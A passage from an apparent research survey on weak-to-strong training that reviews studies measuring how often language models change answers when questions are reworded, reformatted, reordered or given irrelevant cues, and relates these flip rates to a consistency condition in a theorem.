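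Neighbours don't have to be synonymous, but they should share a true label. Otherwise even a perfect student would label them differently, which would add to its flip rate. Srikanth and colleagues used this looser standard, accepting "The man saved 10% with a coupon" as a paraphrase of "The man got a discount" because the extra detail did not affect the answer to the reasoning problem.

The most important pairs are those where the teacher is right on one wording and wrong on the other, because the correct label has to carry over between them. Ordinary paraphrase tests have no teacher, so they do not single out these pairs. Suppose 10 of 1,000 review–paraphrase pairs are like this. One student flips on exactly those 10 and corrects none of the teacher's errors on them, so its disagreement is only 1%. Another student flips on none of the 10 but on 50 of the other 990, so its disagreement is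 5%. If it is right on the wordings in the 10 pairs that the teacher got right, it corrects all 10 of the teacher's errors there.

A useful test would therefore report the flip rate on such pairs separately. One could reuse the pairs Lang and colleagues generated to estimate expansion, and count how often the student changes its label between the two wordings. The theorem's tolerance η would still require measuring γ on ordinary paraphrases as well.

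### Ruling out false flips

Some measured flips do not come from inconsistency, and the limits on γ are so low that a few percent of such errors can decide the result. For example, if 3% of the paraphrases change the true label, a perfect student has a measured γ of 3%, which exceeds the 2.6% limit calculated for negative film reviews.

Researchers check that paraphrases preserve the question's meaning. Faghih and colleagues kept a paraphrase only if one language model judged it equivalent and a second found that each wording implied the other. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed with these checks in 92–98% of cases, depending on the dataset. When they also required GPT-5's approval on a set of school mathematics problems, LLaMA-3 8B's mismatch rate fell only from 13.7% to 13.1%, while GPT-4.1's fell from 3.1% to 2.0%. The comparison is not exact, because the stricter check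 also left fewer paraphrases per question, but it suggests that invalid paraphrases can account for a substantial part of the mismatches in a very consistent model.

The same problem can affect instructions. An earlier version of Bellibatlu and colleagues' benchmark had a template that reversed the meaning of the two answers, which inflated the disagreement of every model they tested. They now check automatically that both wordings request the same labels and give each the same meaning.

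Random decoding is another source of false flips. A model that samples its answers can give two different answers to the same prompt. Lu and colleagues measured higher sensitivity with sampling than when the model always chose the most probable next token. Deterministic decoding removes this noise. Where it is unavailable, researchers can take a majority vote over several runs (*Compared to What?* (2026) uses three) or measure the noise and subtract it.

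Bellibatlu and colleagues ran each wording twice and subtracted the disagreement between identical prompts from the disagreement between wordings. This difference underestimates the true flip rate when a model is very noisy. With two labels and independent noise, if the true flip rate between wordings is t and identical runs disagree at rate n, the difference is t(1 − 2n). At n = 0.1 the subtraction recovers 80% of the true flip rate, but at n = 0.4 it recovers only 20%. The researchers therefore do not interpret results when a model's answers to identical prompts agree less than 90% of the time.

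Errors in extracting the answer from a model's text can also look like flips. Sadanandan and Behzadan excluded responses that their software could not read as yes or no, which made up 3.2–8.7% of the total, depending on the model. This avoids counting false flips but may hide real ones, such as when a model answers "yes" to one wording and "possibly" to another. Reporting γ twice, once with all unreadable answers counted as flips and once with them counted as agreement, would show how much γ depends on them. The problem doesn't arise for a student fine-tuned as a classifier, because its label comes directly from the probabilities it assigns to the permitted labels.

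## How often do answers change when a question is reworded?

Early tests on pretrained language models found that small changes in wording could alter an answer. In *Improving the Robustness of Question Answering Systems to Question Paraphrasing*, Gan and Ng (2019) tested three systems trained on SQuAD, a dataset in which the answer to each question is a phrase from an accompanying Wikipedia paragraph. They generated paraphrases with a neural network and kept 1,062 that two annotators both judged equivalent to the original. BERT, an early pretrained model, found the exact answer for 83.6% of the original questions and 79.9% of the paraphrases. In one case, a right answer became wrong when "happening to" changed to "going on with". Gan and Ng also reworded 56 questions by hand, using terms that appear near a wrong answer in the paragraph. On these, BERT's score fell from 82.1% to 57.1%.

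*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) tested models on reworded fill-in-the-blank sentences, such as "Homeland premiered on ..." and "Homeland originally aired on ...", and counted how often two wordings produced the same answer from a fixed list. The most consistent model, BERT-large, gave the same answer for 61.1% of pairs, an average disagreement γ of about 39%. The least consistent did so for 49.8%. Bad paraphrases explain little of the disagreement, since annotators accepted 95.5% of a sample. Missing knowledge explains some of it, since BERT-large's agreement was 65% on facts it got right with at least one wording and 48% on the others.

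### Stable accuracy, unstable answers

Faghih and colleagues tested much newer models on open-ended questions. Their 13 models include six sizes of Qwen-3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and four GPT models up to GPT-4.1. The questions come from the benchmarks SimpleQA (short factual questions), TruthfulQA, GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH-500 (harder mathematics). All models used deterministic decoding.

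GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, following cues such as "reorder the clauses" or "use a casual tone". The researchers discarded any that shared more than 80% of their words with the original, then applied their two automatic equivalence checks. GSM8K questions averaged 8.4 paraphrases each. Human agreement with these checks was lowest for GSM8K, at 92%.

Accuracy averaged over all wordings was mostly within five points of accuracy on the original questions, and the largest drop was 7.3 points. Outcomes on individual questions were much less stable. The outcome for the original wording differed from the most common outcome on up to 23% of questions (the mismatch rate), and the split-set rate reached 47.6%.

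The GSM8K results show how this depends on the model. In the table, "correct answers lost" is the share of questions answered correctly in the original wording whose most common outcome is wrong. The last two columns give the disagreement between two random wordings.

| Model | Split-set rate | Correct answers lost | Disagreement in correctness | Disagreement in answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 47.6% | 16.0% | 23% | 42% |
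| Qwen-3 1.7B | 31.7% | 7.9% | 16% | 23% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 23.1% | 3.2% | 12% | 15% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 20.8% | 3.5% | 11% | 13% |
| Qwen-3 14B | 17.2% | 2.5% | 9% | 11% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 16.5% | 3.2% | 9% | 11% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.1% | 1.9% | 8% | 10% |

The reported split-set rates are probably too low. Answers to two random wordings of one question can differ in correctness at most half the time, so a disagreement of 9% requires at least about 17% of the sets to be split, which is more than the 16.5% reported for Qwen-3 32B. Another breakdown in the same paper implies rates of about 65% for the smallest model, 29% for Qwen-3 32B and 26% for GPT-4.1. The larger models are more consistent under both sets of rates.

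Invalid paraphrases, by contrast, would inflate the measured disagreement. Annotators disagreed with the checks on about 8% of the GSM8K pairs. If the annotators were right and those paraphrases asked a different question, they alone could produce as much disagreement as GPT-4.1 showed. The "correct answers lost" column is less affected, because a few bad paraphrases rarely change the most common outcome.

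Deterministic decoding also leaves some noise. A follow-up study, *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), reports that when the same GSM8K prompts were run twice, 1.2% to 2.3% of outcomes changed, depending on the model. Rewording clearly has an effect beyond this noise. With random sampling, Qwen-3 8B's answers to TruthfulQA questions differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording stayed the same and 17.2% when it changed. The same pattern held in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. But noise of 1–2% is large compared with a limit on γ of 2.6%, let alone 0.5%.

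All the correctness figures in the table fall between the two limits on γ for negative film reviews, 2.6% and about 33%, so they can't be used to determine whether a model meets the condition. "Correct answers lost" is more informative because it is close to a lower bound on the non-robust share ρ among questions that the model answers correctly. On GSM8K, it is below the limit of 26% for every model, including the smallest.

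Models lose some of their correct answers when factual questions are reworded, and the share varies by model. GPT-4.1 lost 6% of its correct answers on TruthfulQA and 11% on SimpleQA, while Qwen-3 1.7B lost 34% on TruthfulQA and GPT-4o lost 32% on SimpleQA. GPT-4o declined to answer more than half of the SimpleQA questions, so some of its losses are probably refusals, which a classifier with two labels cannot produce.

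### Multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice tests are closer to text classification, where the student chooses from a fixed list of labels. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 34 models about 53,000 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each question, and the answer options and their order stayed the same. On average across the models, 15–30% of questions received at least two different answers, depending on the benchmark. With five paraphrases per question, these figures are compatible with a γ anywhere from 3% to 30%.

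The share of questions with a single consistent answer fell with each paraphrase that Lunardi and colleagues added. They interpret this orderly decline as evidence that the paraphrases preserved the meaning. This is weak evidence, because paraphrases that changed the meaning would also produce a decline. Adding the paraphrases in reverse order gave almost the same decline, but this only shows that the first and last paraphrases were about equally disruptive.

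The researchers instructed GPT-4o mini to complete any sentence fragments. But one of the benchmarks, HellaSwag, asks for the best continuation of an unfinished text, so completing the text could change which option is right. The study leaves manual checks to future work, so its rates are best read as upper estimates for this set of models and rewordings.

*LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) reports a smaller test on ARC, a set of school science questions. Two 7-billion-parameter models each answered about 600 questions, first as written and then as reworded by the other model. Accuracy fell by 6 to 10 percentage points, which implies that the answers to at least 6–10% of the questions changed.

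Of these studies, this one had the weakest checks on whether paraphrases kept the original meaning. A paraphrase passed if it differed from the original and was not too short, and Navarro Carranza found by hand some paraphrases that had added or dropped information. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from altered questions. When a paraphrase repeatedly failed the checks, the study used the original question instead, which would hide some answer changes.

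Both studies raise the possibility that models had seen the test questions in training. In Lunardi and colleagues' data, 28 of the 34 models did better on the original wording of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, than on typical paraphrases. Memorisation cannot fully explain paraphrase sensitivity, because Faghih and colleagues found that many answers flipped from wrong to right. But memorisation would still matter for weak-to-strong training, where the inputs the guarantee covers are usually the student's own training data. A student that memorised the label for one exact wording could easily give a paraphrase a different label.

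### Larger models are usually more consistent

In the GSM8K table, the disagreement in correctness falls from 23% to 12% as model size increases from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, but another eightfold increase only reduces it to 9%. Part of this levelling off may be due to the invalid paraphrases, which set a minimum disagreement rate for every model.

Earlier models showed a weaker effect. Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, repeated the test of Elazar and colleagues on a cleaned version of the data. Agreement between wordings rose from 67% for LLaMA with 7 billion parameters to 71% with 65 billion, about one point per doubling in size. A model with only 330 million parameters reached 74% when it could look up passages from Wikipedia. This suggests much of the inconsistency on such questions comes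 from uncertain recall of facts. A student that judges the sentiment of a film review has most of the evidence in its input, so these figures may be too pessimistic for that kind of task.

Very weak models may also be consistent because they ignore the question. Lunardi and colleagues found that accuracy and consistency had a correlation of −0.51 among models with up to 15 billion parameters and +0.79 among larger models. Six of the small models had almost identical accuracies of 22–27% on questions with four options, which suggests that they picked the same option number whatever the question was. They resemble the classifier that labels every review negative, which the theorem excludes despite its perfect consistency.

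The follow-up by Faghih and colleagues compares neighbouring sizes within the Qwen-3, Gemma-3 and GPT-4.1 families and divides questions into those a model gets right under every wording, under only some wordings ("mixed"), or under none. On GSM8K, moving to the next larger model raised the share right under every wording from 68% to 81% on average and lowered the mixed share from 28% to 17%. On TruthfulQA, the share right under every wording rose from 16% to 23%, but the mixed share hardly changed (56% to 54%). The larger models answered some previously mixed questions correctly under every wording, while other questions that had always failed became mixed.

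So accuracy can improve with scale without a comparable improvement in consistency. The TruthfulQA figures are much higher than the split-set rates in the team's first study, where the median model's rate was 31%. The two studies used different models, paraphrase filters and grading schemes, so the trend with model size is more trustworthy than the absolute rates.

Models of the same size can also differ in how consistently they answer reworded questions. The 8-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-3 and LLaMA-3.1 had almost the same average accuracy over all wordings of the MMLU questions, but LLaMA-3, the older model, was 10 percentage points more likely to answer five random wordings of a question all correctly.

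### Reasoning before answering

Qwen-3 models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In the first study by Faghih and colleagues, this lowered the mismatch rate for all six sizes on TruthfulQA, GSM8K and MATH-500. For the model with 8 billion parameters, it fell from 15.7% to 8.0% on TruthfulQA, from 4.8% to 2.8% on GSM8K and from 8.4% to 2.2% on MATH-500. (The comparisons are not exact, because the sets of gradable questions differed, especially on TruthfulQA.)

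The MATH-500 results are the best in the study. With reasoning, all models with at least 1.7 billion parameters gave different answers to only 2–3% of pairs of wordings, compared with 6–19% without it. The rate with reasoning is close to the limit of 2.6% for negative film reviews. But these models got at least 98% of the original questions right, so there were few questions on which they could have been uncertain.

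On SimpleQA, reasoning raised the mismatch rate for four of the six sizes. The most extreme case was Qwen-3 0.6B, whose rate rose from 9% to 28%. Without reasoning, this model declined to answer 90% of the questions, which kept its mismatch rate low. With reasoning, it declined only 38% and got nearly all the others wrong.

Reasoning also made answers to multiple-choice questions less consistent. In the follow-up study, it lowered the average accuracy of the Qwen-3 models on MMLU by only 3 points, but the share of questions they got right under every wording fell from 52% to 41%. The share they got right under some wordings and wrong under others rose from 35% to 49%. When Lunardi and colleagues prompted models to reason step by step and took a majority vote over five sampled chains of reasoning, consistency fell by about 7%, although accuracy usually improved slightly.

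This may be because a longer derivation has more points where a small difference in wording can change the result. On mathematics problems, the gain from working through the steps evidently outweighs this. A student fine-tuned in the usual way as a classifier outputs its label directly, so neither effect would apply.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

Newer models are very consistent on easy questions with simple rewordings. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, built 350 sets of short logic questions, each with a base question and four rewritten versions. In April 2026 they tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, a model trained for reasoning.

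When the rewording changed only the surface form, mostly by using the passive voice, the models answered both versions correctly in 94.0–99.7% of cases. The flip rate was therefore at most 6% for the least consistent model, 1.3% for GPT-5.4 and 0.3% for o4-mini. The upper bound for GPT-5.4 is about half the film-review limit on γ.

The models made more errors on rewritings that keep the answer but change the logical form. One type replaces a question such as "Is it true that cats are mammals?" with one that negates the statement twice. GPT-5.4-mini got both versions right in 85% of these cases and GPT-5.4 in 93%. Another type replaces a rule with its contrapositive, so that "if it is raining, the ground is wet" becomes "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". GPT-5.4-mini got both versions right in 72% of these cases and GPT-5.4 in 94%. The larger model therefore did better on difficult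 rewritings, while both models scored 98.7% on simple ones, which left almost no room for improvement.

Gu and Chen checked all questions and labels by hand, but without independent annotators. The bigger limitation is that the questions come from templates, and people seldom write such double negations. The surface rewritings are therefore the more relevant test for the theorem, though still a narrow one, because there is only one per question.

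Reasoning again helped unevenly. With it, GPT-5.4-mini got all five versions right on 85% of sets, up from 60%, while GPT-5.4 stayed at 87%. GPT-5.4 improved from 50% to 94% on nested negations but fell from 92% to 20% on questions about "all" and "some". With reasoning, it wrongly answered "cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions in that category.

The follow-up by Faghih and colleagues tests GPT-5.4-mini on a harder task, turning a request into a correct call to a software tool. Averaged over wordings, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded about as often as Qwen-3 1.7B, but it was more consistent. It was almost 10 percentage points more likely to succeed on all five wordings of the same request.

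Other recent studies are less informative about how often answers change. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) asked two chatbots 15 questions about bird flu, using the original wording and five rephrasings of each question. A model that compares the meaning of texts rated the answers as highly similar, but two long answers can be similar overall and still contradict each other on the point that matters. In *AlienBench* (2026), which scores the novelty of imagined creatures, the average score of Claude Opus 5.5 ranged from 3.8 to 6.6 across six wordings of the same request. Wording evidently still affects what a recent model produces, but this result doesn't show that the model contradicts itself, since it can imagine different creatures without contradiction.

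### Prompted models and trained classifiers

Almost all of these models were general-purpose systems answering from a prompt, without training on the task. A strong student in a weak-to-strong experiment is trained on thousands of labelled examples of one task and usually chooses between a few fixed labels. It also typically reads a whole text, such as a review, which has more redundancy than a short question, so changing a few words leaves most of the evidence in place. These differences could make the student more consistent than the models above, although errors in the weak labels could make it less consistent.

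The exception is Gan and Ng's study, whose three systems were all trained on SQuAD. The systems still lost 2–4 points of accuracy on paraphrases approved by human annotators, so training on a task does not by itself remove the sensitivity to rewording. But these systems date from 2018 or earlier and learned from correct labels. They also had to locate a phrase in a paragraph, so their answers could change in many more ways than a choice between "positive" and "negative".

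## Do formatting, option order and irrelevant cues change answers?

Even when a question keeps its exact wording, the format around it may differ, the answer options may appear in another order, or the prompt may contain a cue that has nothing to do with the right answer. Language models react to all three changes, in some experiments far more strongly than to paraphrases. But the consistency condition only covers changes that turn one plausible input in the student's data into another, and many of the tested changes don't do this.

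### Formats around the question

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) presents a grammar that generates equivalent prompt formats. The formats differ in the separator between a field name such as "Passage" and its text, the capitalisation of field names, the spacing between fields, and the style of option labels, for example "(A)" or "[A]". The words stay the same, so there is little doubt that the formats mean the same thing.

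One study tested six models, including GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2 with up to 70 billion parameters, on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. Each prompt contained one or more solved examples in the same format as the question. With ten random formats per task, the median gap in performance between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points. The largest gap was 76 points, for LLaMA-2 13B. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning (training a model to follow instructions) did not remove the effect. The format could also change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2 13B or 70B led the other by at least 2 points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other model led by at least 2 points in another.

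Two formats whose accuracies are 76 points apart must give different answers to at least 76% of the questions. The typical spread of 7.5 points over ten formats is less informative, because it only guarantees that pairs of formats disagree on an average of at least 1.5% of the questions.

In a weak-to-strong dataset with one fixed template, these alternative formats are not neighbours. However, the formatting inside an input could still vary. For example, versions of the same film review with or without paragraph breaks or words in capitals do belong to its neighbourhood.

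The experiments with the grammar do not measure how models react to changes inside the input. Lu and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that models react less to these changes than to changes in the surrounding prompt. They used gradients to estimate how much each token influences the output of four models with up to 6 billion parameters. Tokens in the surrounding prompt had more influence on average than tokens in the input. This may not hold for a student fine-tuned with a fixed template, because the student can only tell training examples apart by their inputs.

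### Is the sensitivity an artifact of scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. The templates differ in how they word the instruction, label the options and request the answer.

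Researchers often score multiple-choice questions by log-likelihood. They calculate how probable each option is as a continuation of the prompt and count the most probable one as the model's choice. With this method, Gemma-2 9B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, the harder part of the ARC science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When Hua and colleagues instead let the model write its answers and had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether each one matched the correct answer, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points and the mean accuracy was 90%. The result was almost identical with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

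Guessing among four options would give about 25% accuracy. This suggests that, under some templates, the scoring compared continuations that the model was very unlikely to write. Rule-based scoring need not cause this problem. On MATH, where the rules recognised equivalent formulas, model rankings were as stable across templates as with a model judge. Qwen-2 7B was an exception among the open models, since log-likelihood scoring did not greatly increase its variation on ARC-Challenge.

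It is unclear how much of the earlier effect this explains, because Hua and colleagues tested none of the models that Sclar and colleagues used. Sclar and colleagues mostly ranked the probabilities of the valid answers, which is open to the same objection. They found even larger spreads when they checked whether the model's written output began with the right answer, but that method is also rigid, since it would mark a correct answer in an unexpected form as wrong.

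A stable average can also hide changes in individual answers, as it does in Hua and colleagues' data. To validate the model judge, they asked people to grade one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates.

| Benchmark | Model | Same correctness under all 12 templates | Implied disagreement between two templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2 | 86% | 2–8% |
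| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2 | 80% | 3–11% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma-2 | 52% | 8–16% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% | 6–14% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% | 5–11% |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% | 2–7% |
| All six | | 73% | 4–9% |

The ranges in the last column follow from the published figures. Twelve templates form 66 pairs, of which 11 disagree if one template gives a different outcome from the rest, and 36 disagree if the outcomes split evenly. Hua and colleagues also report Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, and these values lower some of the ranges' upper limits.

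For Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, one can calculate the disagreement more precisely, because its accuracy is known to be about 90%. Two random gradings with that accuracy would disagree 18% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.77 means the actual disagreement is 23% of that, or about 4%. If flips between right and wrong on different questions are unrelated, 4% disagreement on a test of roughly 1,200 questions produces a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, close to the reported 0.5 points.

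Hua and colleagues take the human grades as evidence that templates have minimal impact on correctness. This is reasonable for average accuracy but not for individual questions, since almost half of the questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, had mixed outcomes across templates. The percentages are rough because each benchmark had 50 questions, but sampling error cannot explain a share this high.

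### Close calls in a classifier

A student fine-tuned as a classifier resembles the log-likelihood setting more than the judged one, because its answer is the permitted label with the highest score, with no written text for a judge to interpret. However, fine-tuning with a fixed template removes part of the problem that Hua and colleagues describe. A chat model may be about to begin its reply with "The answer is", which makes "A" and "B" both very improbable as the next token, so comparing their probabilities can be almost arbitrary. Fine-tuning puts nearly all the probability on the permitted labels, and the fixed template keeps the format the same as in training.

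*Look at the Text* (2024) had made a similar argument about changes to the answer options. It compared the first-token probabilities of instruction-tuned models with the answers the same models wrote out, and concluded that the models choose more robustly than first-token tests suggest. This offers little reassurance about classifiers, which output only scores.

A model's answer can still flip when two labels have almost the same score. Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, read the answers of 41 open models from the probabilities of the option letters. They rotated the options of each question so that every option appeared once in every position. Answers changed mainly where the two leading options were close in probability. For a typical model and benchmark, if a question whose answer changed is paired at random with one whose answer did not, the question that changed has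 the smaller probability gap 85% of the time.

In one example, they asked Phi-3-mini what type of energy a radiator gives off. The model correctly chose "heat" when that was option A. With "electrical" at A and "heat" at B, it gave "electrical" a probability of 56% and "heat" 44%. It chose option A in all four orders, so it was wrong in three.

A fine-tuned classifier may be nearly undecided on fewer inputs, but a small change to those inputs can also flip its answer. The consistency assumption is easier to meet if flips fall mostly on a few inputs the classifier is uncertain about. This helps much less if those inputs are the ones that connect examples the teacher labels correctly to examples it labels incorrectly.

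### Position bias and label-token bias

A model that favours certain options regardless of their content could be reacting to an option's position (position bias) or to the letter in front of it (label-token bias). Position and letter normally coincide, because the first option is always A.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, tested GPT-4 and its predecessor InstructGPT on five benchmarks. For each question, they used the correct answer to find the option orders that most helped and most hurt the model. On logical deduction problems with three options, GPT-4 scored 92.3% with the original order, 84.2% with the worst and 97.3% with the best. On abstract algebra, InstructGPT scored 33% with the original order, 2% with the worst and 72% with the best. Across models and benchmarks, the gap between the best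 and worst orders ranged from about 13 to 75 percentage points.

The upper figure is the share of questions that the model gets right in at least one order, and the lower figure is the share it gets right in every order. The gap is therefore a split-set rate, the share of questions it gets right in some orders but not others. It is not the difference between two prompts, since the best order varies from question to question. If the researchers tried all six orders of the logical deduction options, GPT-4's gap of 13 points means that its correctness differed between two random orders about 4–8% of the time.

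Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models and moved the correct answer to the same letter in every question. LLaMA 30B's accuracy on MMLU was 68.2% with all correct answers at A and 41.2% with all of them at D. GPT-3.5 did best with them at C (74.2%) and worst at D (60.9%). Moving the correct answers from A to D therefore changed LLaMA's answers on at least 27% of the questions, and moving them from C to D changed GPT-3.5's on at least 13%.

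To separate letter bias from position bias, Zheng and colleagues first shuffled the letters, so that the first option might be labelled B and the second D. Shuffling would have spread a bias towards positions evenly over the letters, but GPT-3.5's accuracy still depended on which letter was correct. The standard deviation across the four letters was 5.1 points, compared with 5.5 in the normal arrangement. They then removed the letters and asked the model to write out the option it chose, and the standard deviation across the four positions was only 1.0. The letters therefore caused most of GPT-3.5's bias. Removing them reduced bias less consistently in other models. LLaMA 30B still showed a pronounced bias, and the bias of LLaMA-2 70B on MMLU increased slightly.

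Ok and colleagues tested whether a preference for one letter is the main reason models change their answers when the options are reordered. They used a correction proposed by Zheng and colleagues, which estimates how much a model favours each letter and divides the preference out. On average, the accuracy gap between the best and worst letter for the correct answer fell from 16.7 to 9.6 points, but the share of questions whose answer changed between orders stayed almost the same, because nearly as many questions started flipping as stopped. This suggests that letter preference is not the main reason for flips. A student could likewise learn to use each label with the right overall frequency and still be inconsistent on individual inputs.

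A second method, which combines each order with its reverse and picks the option with the highest product of probabilities, was more effective against flips. It stopped answers from changing on 16% of the questions and introduced changes on 1%. But on about two in five of the questions that became stable, the model settled on a wrong answer. Stability on wrong answers doesn't count toward the consistency the theorem needs, because its proof relies on consistency only where the student is right.

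According to Ok and colleagues, the second method reduced the number of questions whose answers changed by about a third. This implies that answers to roughly 45% of all questions changed before the method was applied. That average includes models with only half a billion parameters and questions with up to ten options, so it overstates how often a capable student's answers would change.

### Option order in newer models

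*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test of moving all correct answers to one letter, using models up to GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. The table shows the gap in English MMLU accuracy between the best and worst letter, in percentage points. None of the models used an extended reasoning mode, but for the last column the prompt asked them to think step by step.

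| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer after five examples | Step-by-step answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have less position bias. Their step-by-step results support this fairly well, but their results for direct answers, which are the closer comparison for a classifier, do not. When answering directly, Qwen3 235B had a larger gap than the version with 8 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-V4 had a larger gap than its smaller predecessor.

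The five examples increased the gap for some models, most of all for Qwen3 1.7B. Li and colleagues suggest that the correct answers in these examples may have been unevenly distributed across the letters, so that the models learned to prefer some letters. They did not test this by balancing the letters. If they are right, a few examples can teach a small model an irrelevant pattern that it then follows on new questions.

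Performance in English can also be misleading. With step-by-step answers, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 3.6 points in English but 20.8 in Chinese.

Ok and colleagues tested three OpenAI models from 2026 on 535 MMLU questions, with the answer options for each question in four different orders. These models can give different answers to the same prompt, so the researchers also repeated one order.

| Model | Questions with at least two different answers over four orders | Answers that changed when the prompt was repeated | Answers that changed when the order changed |
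|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.6% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 11.6% | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 34.2% | 16.8% | 21.0% |

Reordering had a statistically clear effect only on GPT-6 Luna. For the other two models, answers changed about as often when the prompt stayed the same. Even with this noise included, GPT-6.1 Sol's total change rate of 1.6% is below the 2.6% limit on γ calculated for negative film reviews. GPT-6 Luna's results show that a recent model can still be inconsistent, although most of its changes would have occurred without reordering.

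### When a reordered question is a neighbour

Many classification datasets have no answer options to reorder. For example, the student may read a review and output one of two labels. If a dataset has multiple-choice questions with randomly ordered options, every order was equally likely, so reordered questions come from the same distribution as the originals even if the template is fixed.

Reordered versions of a question still may not qualify as neighbours, because neighbours should share a true label. If the labels are letters, moving the correct option from A to C changes the true label. Only 6 of the 24 possible orders of four options leave the correct option in place and so keep the label. The studies above mainly report what happens when the correct option moves, so one cannot use their figures as γ for a dataset with letter labels.

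A similar problem arises when the task is to compare two chatbot replies, on which Burns and colleagues had poor results. If the student reads both replies and answers "first" or "second", swapping them always reverses the true label, so the swapped comparison is never a neighbour. A student that prefers the first position would make mistakes, but they would count as ordinary errors in the bound. Order cannot affect a student that scores each reply separately.

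### Model judges and irrelevant cues

Researchers have studied irrelevant cues most directly in models that judge other models' outputs. Like a strong student, these judges read a text and return one of a few labels. They may also serve as weak teachers.

A judge's answers can change when the instruction is reworded. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured this effect in 25 judges, after subtracting each judge's disagreement with itself on identical prompts. When judges decided whether a statement was factually correct, rewording the instruction increased disagreement by an average of 5.7 percentage points, with individual judges ranging from 1.2 to 14.0 points. The average increase was 3.4 points when they chose the more relevant of two passages and 4.5 points when they chose the better of two replies.

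The effect was largest, at 18.1 points, when judges rated the coherence of a summary from one to five. Grouping the ratings into high and low reduced it to 7.4 points, so a large part of the instability came from the number of available labels. Weak-to-strong students usually choose between two labels, so they should be less affected. Among Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the largest was not reliably the most stable.

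These results also qualify Hua and colleagues' proposal to replace rigid scoring with a model judge. Their judge received essentially the same instruction for every template, so any sensitivity it had to wording could not show up as variation between templates. If a student always receives the same instruction, its sensitivity to that instruction's wording does not count towards ρ.

*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested cues inside the judged text by asking 11 models which of two chatbot replies was safer. In one test, the replies were identical except for a single added feature, and the right verdict was a tie. For example, both replies contained the same tweets promoting a conspiracy theory, but one began with an apology and a statement that the chatbot could not respond.

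GPT-4 Turbo almost always chose the version with the apology as safer. That version's wins minus its losses equaled 97% of all comparisons. The margin was 83% for GPT-4o and 67% for Claude 3 Haiku. Command R favored the version without the apology, with a margin of −49%, while the larger Command R Plus was almost unaffected. Most judges favored versions without invented references to authorities, and a closing offer of further help had only a weak effect on most of them.

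Choosing between near-identical texts is an artificial task, because even a slight preference can decide every case. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also compared replies from different models, adding the feature being tested to all of one model's replies. The apology raised that model's win rate by 10 to 15 points with five of the judges, including all three GPT-4 models, and by less with most of the others. The order of the replies had the largest effect in this comparison, up to 29 points for Claude 3 Haiku, which favoured the second reply. Lengthening the replies without adding content made little difference.

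All these judges date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may overstate the problem in current models. But this type of variation is relevant to the consistency condition. In a dataset that labels chatbot replies "harmful" or "harmless", adding an apology to the start of a harmful reply doesn't change its true label. Both versions could appear as inputs within one fixed template, so they are neighbours, although the version with the apology may be rare.

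### Cues that coincide with the teacher's errors

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out that high agreement with human labels can hide a judge's reliance on a cue. If 80% of the safe replies in a test set contain an apology, a judge that only looks for apologies will appear to recognise safety. They also found that judges that agreed more with humans were not necessarily more robust to these cues.

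A measured flip rate can fail to reveal the same problem in a weak-to-strong student. Suppose a weak teacher labels every reply that contains an apology as harmless. It then mislabels the 11% of harmful replies that contain one and labels the rest correctly. Rewording a reply seldom adds or removes an apology, so only 1% of the neighbours of a correctly labelled harmful reply contain one.

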